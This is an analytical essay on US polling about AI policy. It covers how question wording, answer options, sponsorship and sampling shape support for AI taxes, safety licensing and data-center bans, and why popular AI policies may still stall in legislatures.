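Safety rules poll highest and AI taxes lowest, but much of that gap comes from how the pollsters asked. Verasight used a checklist, and people can leave an item unchecked without opposing it, so its 39.9 percent for the dividend doesn't mean that 60 percent of Americans reject it. Blue Rose let people answer "not sure," and a quarter did. Among those who chose one of the two taxes, about 64 percent preferred the AI tax.

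Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute asked twice about banning new data centers in people's area, describing the ban the same way each time. The ban got 57 percent support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with safety standards for their AI systems and protections for workers. A poll that offers only licensing or no regulation would probably exaggerate support for licensing in the same way.

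People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But when the same sample was asked to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems until research proved them safe, only 21 percent chose the ban. The two proposals differ, since an AI model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but the gap is too large for all of the 82 percent to be firm supporters of stopping development. The same caution applies to the 86 percent who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

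Some poll questions are written to get a particular answer. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) told 1,016 registered voters that data centers raise energy bills, pollute and take billions in public money while creating few jobs, then asked whether they supported a law that "forces Big Tech, not taxpayers, to pay." Those who answered yes may have been reacting to that description. The question also didn't specify whether companies would pay through a tax, a fee or the end of a tax break.

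ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose of similar methods. In one question, Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers and giving companies incentives that would let them "profit while eliminating jobs." ITIF argues that this question ignores how new technology can raise living standards for nearly everyone, and that the presentation was meant to find messages that help Democrats. Both points are fair, although ITIF opposes AI taxes and has reasons to discredit the results. The criticism applies less to the choice between an AI tax and a wealth tax, because neither option was written to sound bad.

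ITIF also complains that Blue Rose gave too little attention to its most balanced result, in which 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent were pessimistic. But when another question in the same presentation asked about AI's long-term effect on society, only 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent were pessimistic. ITIF calls the first result "actual public sentiment" and doesn't mention the second.

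Even simply asking people whom they will vote for can produce different results for different sponsors. In March 2026, the rival AI super PACs each shared a poll of the primary in which Alex Bores was running. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* called the results "starkly different," and each side's poll suggested that its own ads were working. Sponsors can also choose which polls to release.

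The way pollsters recruit people may also affect the results. In the AI Policy Institute's sample of online volunteers, voters under 35 were the least worried about AI, with 41 percent more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit at random. AP-NORC found that people under 30 worried more than those over 60 about the speed of AI's development, and Annenberg found that young adults expected more harm from AI than older people did. The questions differ, but volunteer panels have had trouble with careless answers from young adults, so the institute's figures for that group deserve less confidence.

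### Costs and opposing arguments

None of the tax polls gave respondents a tax rate or an estimate of what they would pay. Questions about taxing AI companies, like earlier ones about taxing fossil fuel companies, suggest to respondents that somebody else will pay.

An AI tax would probably cost most people much less than the $266 a year expected under Washington's carbon fee. If a 10 percent token tax fell entirely on customers, someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay $24 more a year, plus a share of the tax that businesses passed on in higher prices. Opponents would have a weaker argument about household costs than the oil companies had against the carbon fee, though they could warn about jobs and growth.

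The campaigns appear to have reduced support for the carbon fee by 20 points. An equal drop would cut support for an AI tax from 74 to 54 percent if the tax funds jobs programs, and from 59 to 39 percent if it funds a basic income. Support for the 30-day review would fall from 69 to 49 percent. Nobody knows whether a campaign against an AI tax or a safety rule would be as effective.

The arguments pollsters have tried have had mixed effects. America's New Majority Project, a right-leaning polling effort, asked people around 2024 whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Support rose 14 points after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, but only to 33 percent. The University of Maryland's respondents found the argument about innovation convincing but still wanted a test.

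A basic income is especially hard to evaluate without a price. The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, found support for a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI causes the widespread problems people fear. Its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, asked whether people had $15,000 or $50,000 in mind (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Paying $15,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.9 trillion, far more than any of the proposed AI taxes could raise. Voters who learned this might oppose the payment or want a much higher tax.

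### How much voters care about AI

AI has low salience, meaning that it matters little to voters compared with other issues. In September 2026, Bores's new organization commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last among the 13 issues they said they cared about. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. The organization presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more credible.

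Blue Rose had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues earlier in the year. Even a minor issue will usually rank above some others on a longer list, so the two rankings are fairly consistent. Blue Rose also found that AI had grown in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, shows that people's fears about AI have little effect on their priorities. Jain reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

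Many of these people may not really expect to die, and may have chosen "likely" because the question suggested it. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Both could be true, and neither would make these people likely to base their vote on a licensing bill.

Jobs could matter more to voters because they already care about the economy. A candidate can present Casar's tax as a way to create jobs without asking voters to care about AI, whereas a candidate who supports licensing has to persuade them that a model they have never used might be dangerous. But in early 2026 only 29 percent of Annenberg's respondents were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, while 30 percent weren't working.

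### Why popular policies can stall

A legislator who wants to be reelected has to consider how many people will change their vote over a bill as well as how many agree with it. Suppose 70 percent of voters support AI safety licensing and 30 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would switch their votes over the issue, a legislator who supported licensing would gain the votes of 1.4 percent of the electorate and lose the votes of 3 percent. The same could happen with an AI tax, whose opponents might include business owners who expect to pay more for software.

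If both parties' voters want safety standards, neither party gains much by supporting them unless the other refuses. Voters also don't know which party to reward. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle it better. Rasmussen found a significant Democratic advantage on the issue a week earlier, so a different question may show a larger gap between the parties.

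Distrust also makes it harder to agree on who should regulate AI. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to do it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A licensing office that answered to the president would be less popular than "independent" or "bipartisan" oversight, even though pollsters would count it as government regulation.

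Congress also votes on packages, but polls usually ask about one policy at a time. Most of the federal safety proposals with a serious chance of passing would override some state laws. The AI Policy Institute found that 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50 percent would let states act until Congress does and 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. A bill like the FRONTIER Act combines popular safety rules with limits on the states, so supporters and opponents can each cite a poll in their favor.

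Opinion has moved faster on data centers, which people can see. In the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, far too large a change to be chance. Demand for more AI regulation barely changed. That may be one reason some states have ended tax breaks for data centers but none has taxed tokens or licensed frontier models.

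Jain thinks that once the harm becomes real to people, opinion on AI could shift as quickly as it did on abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022.
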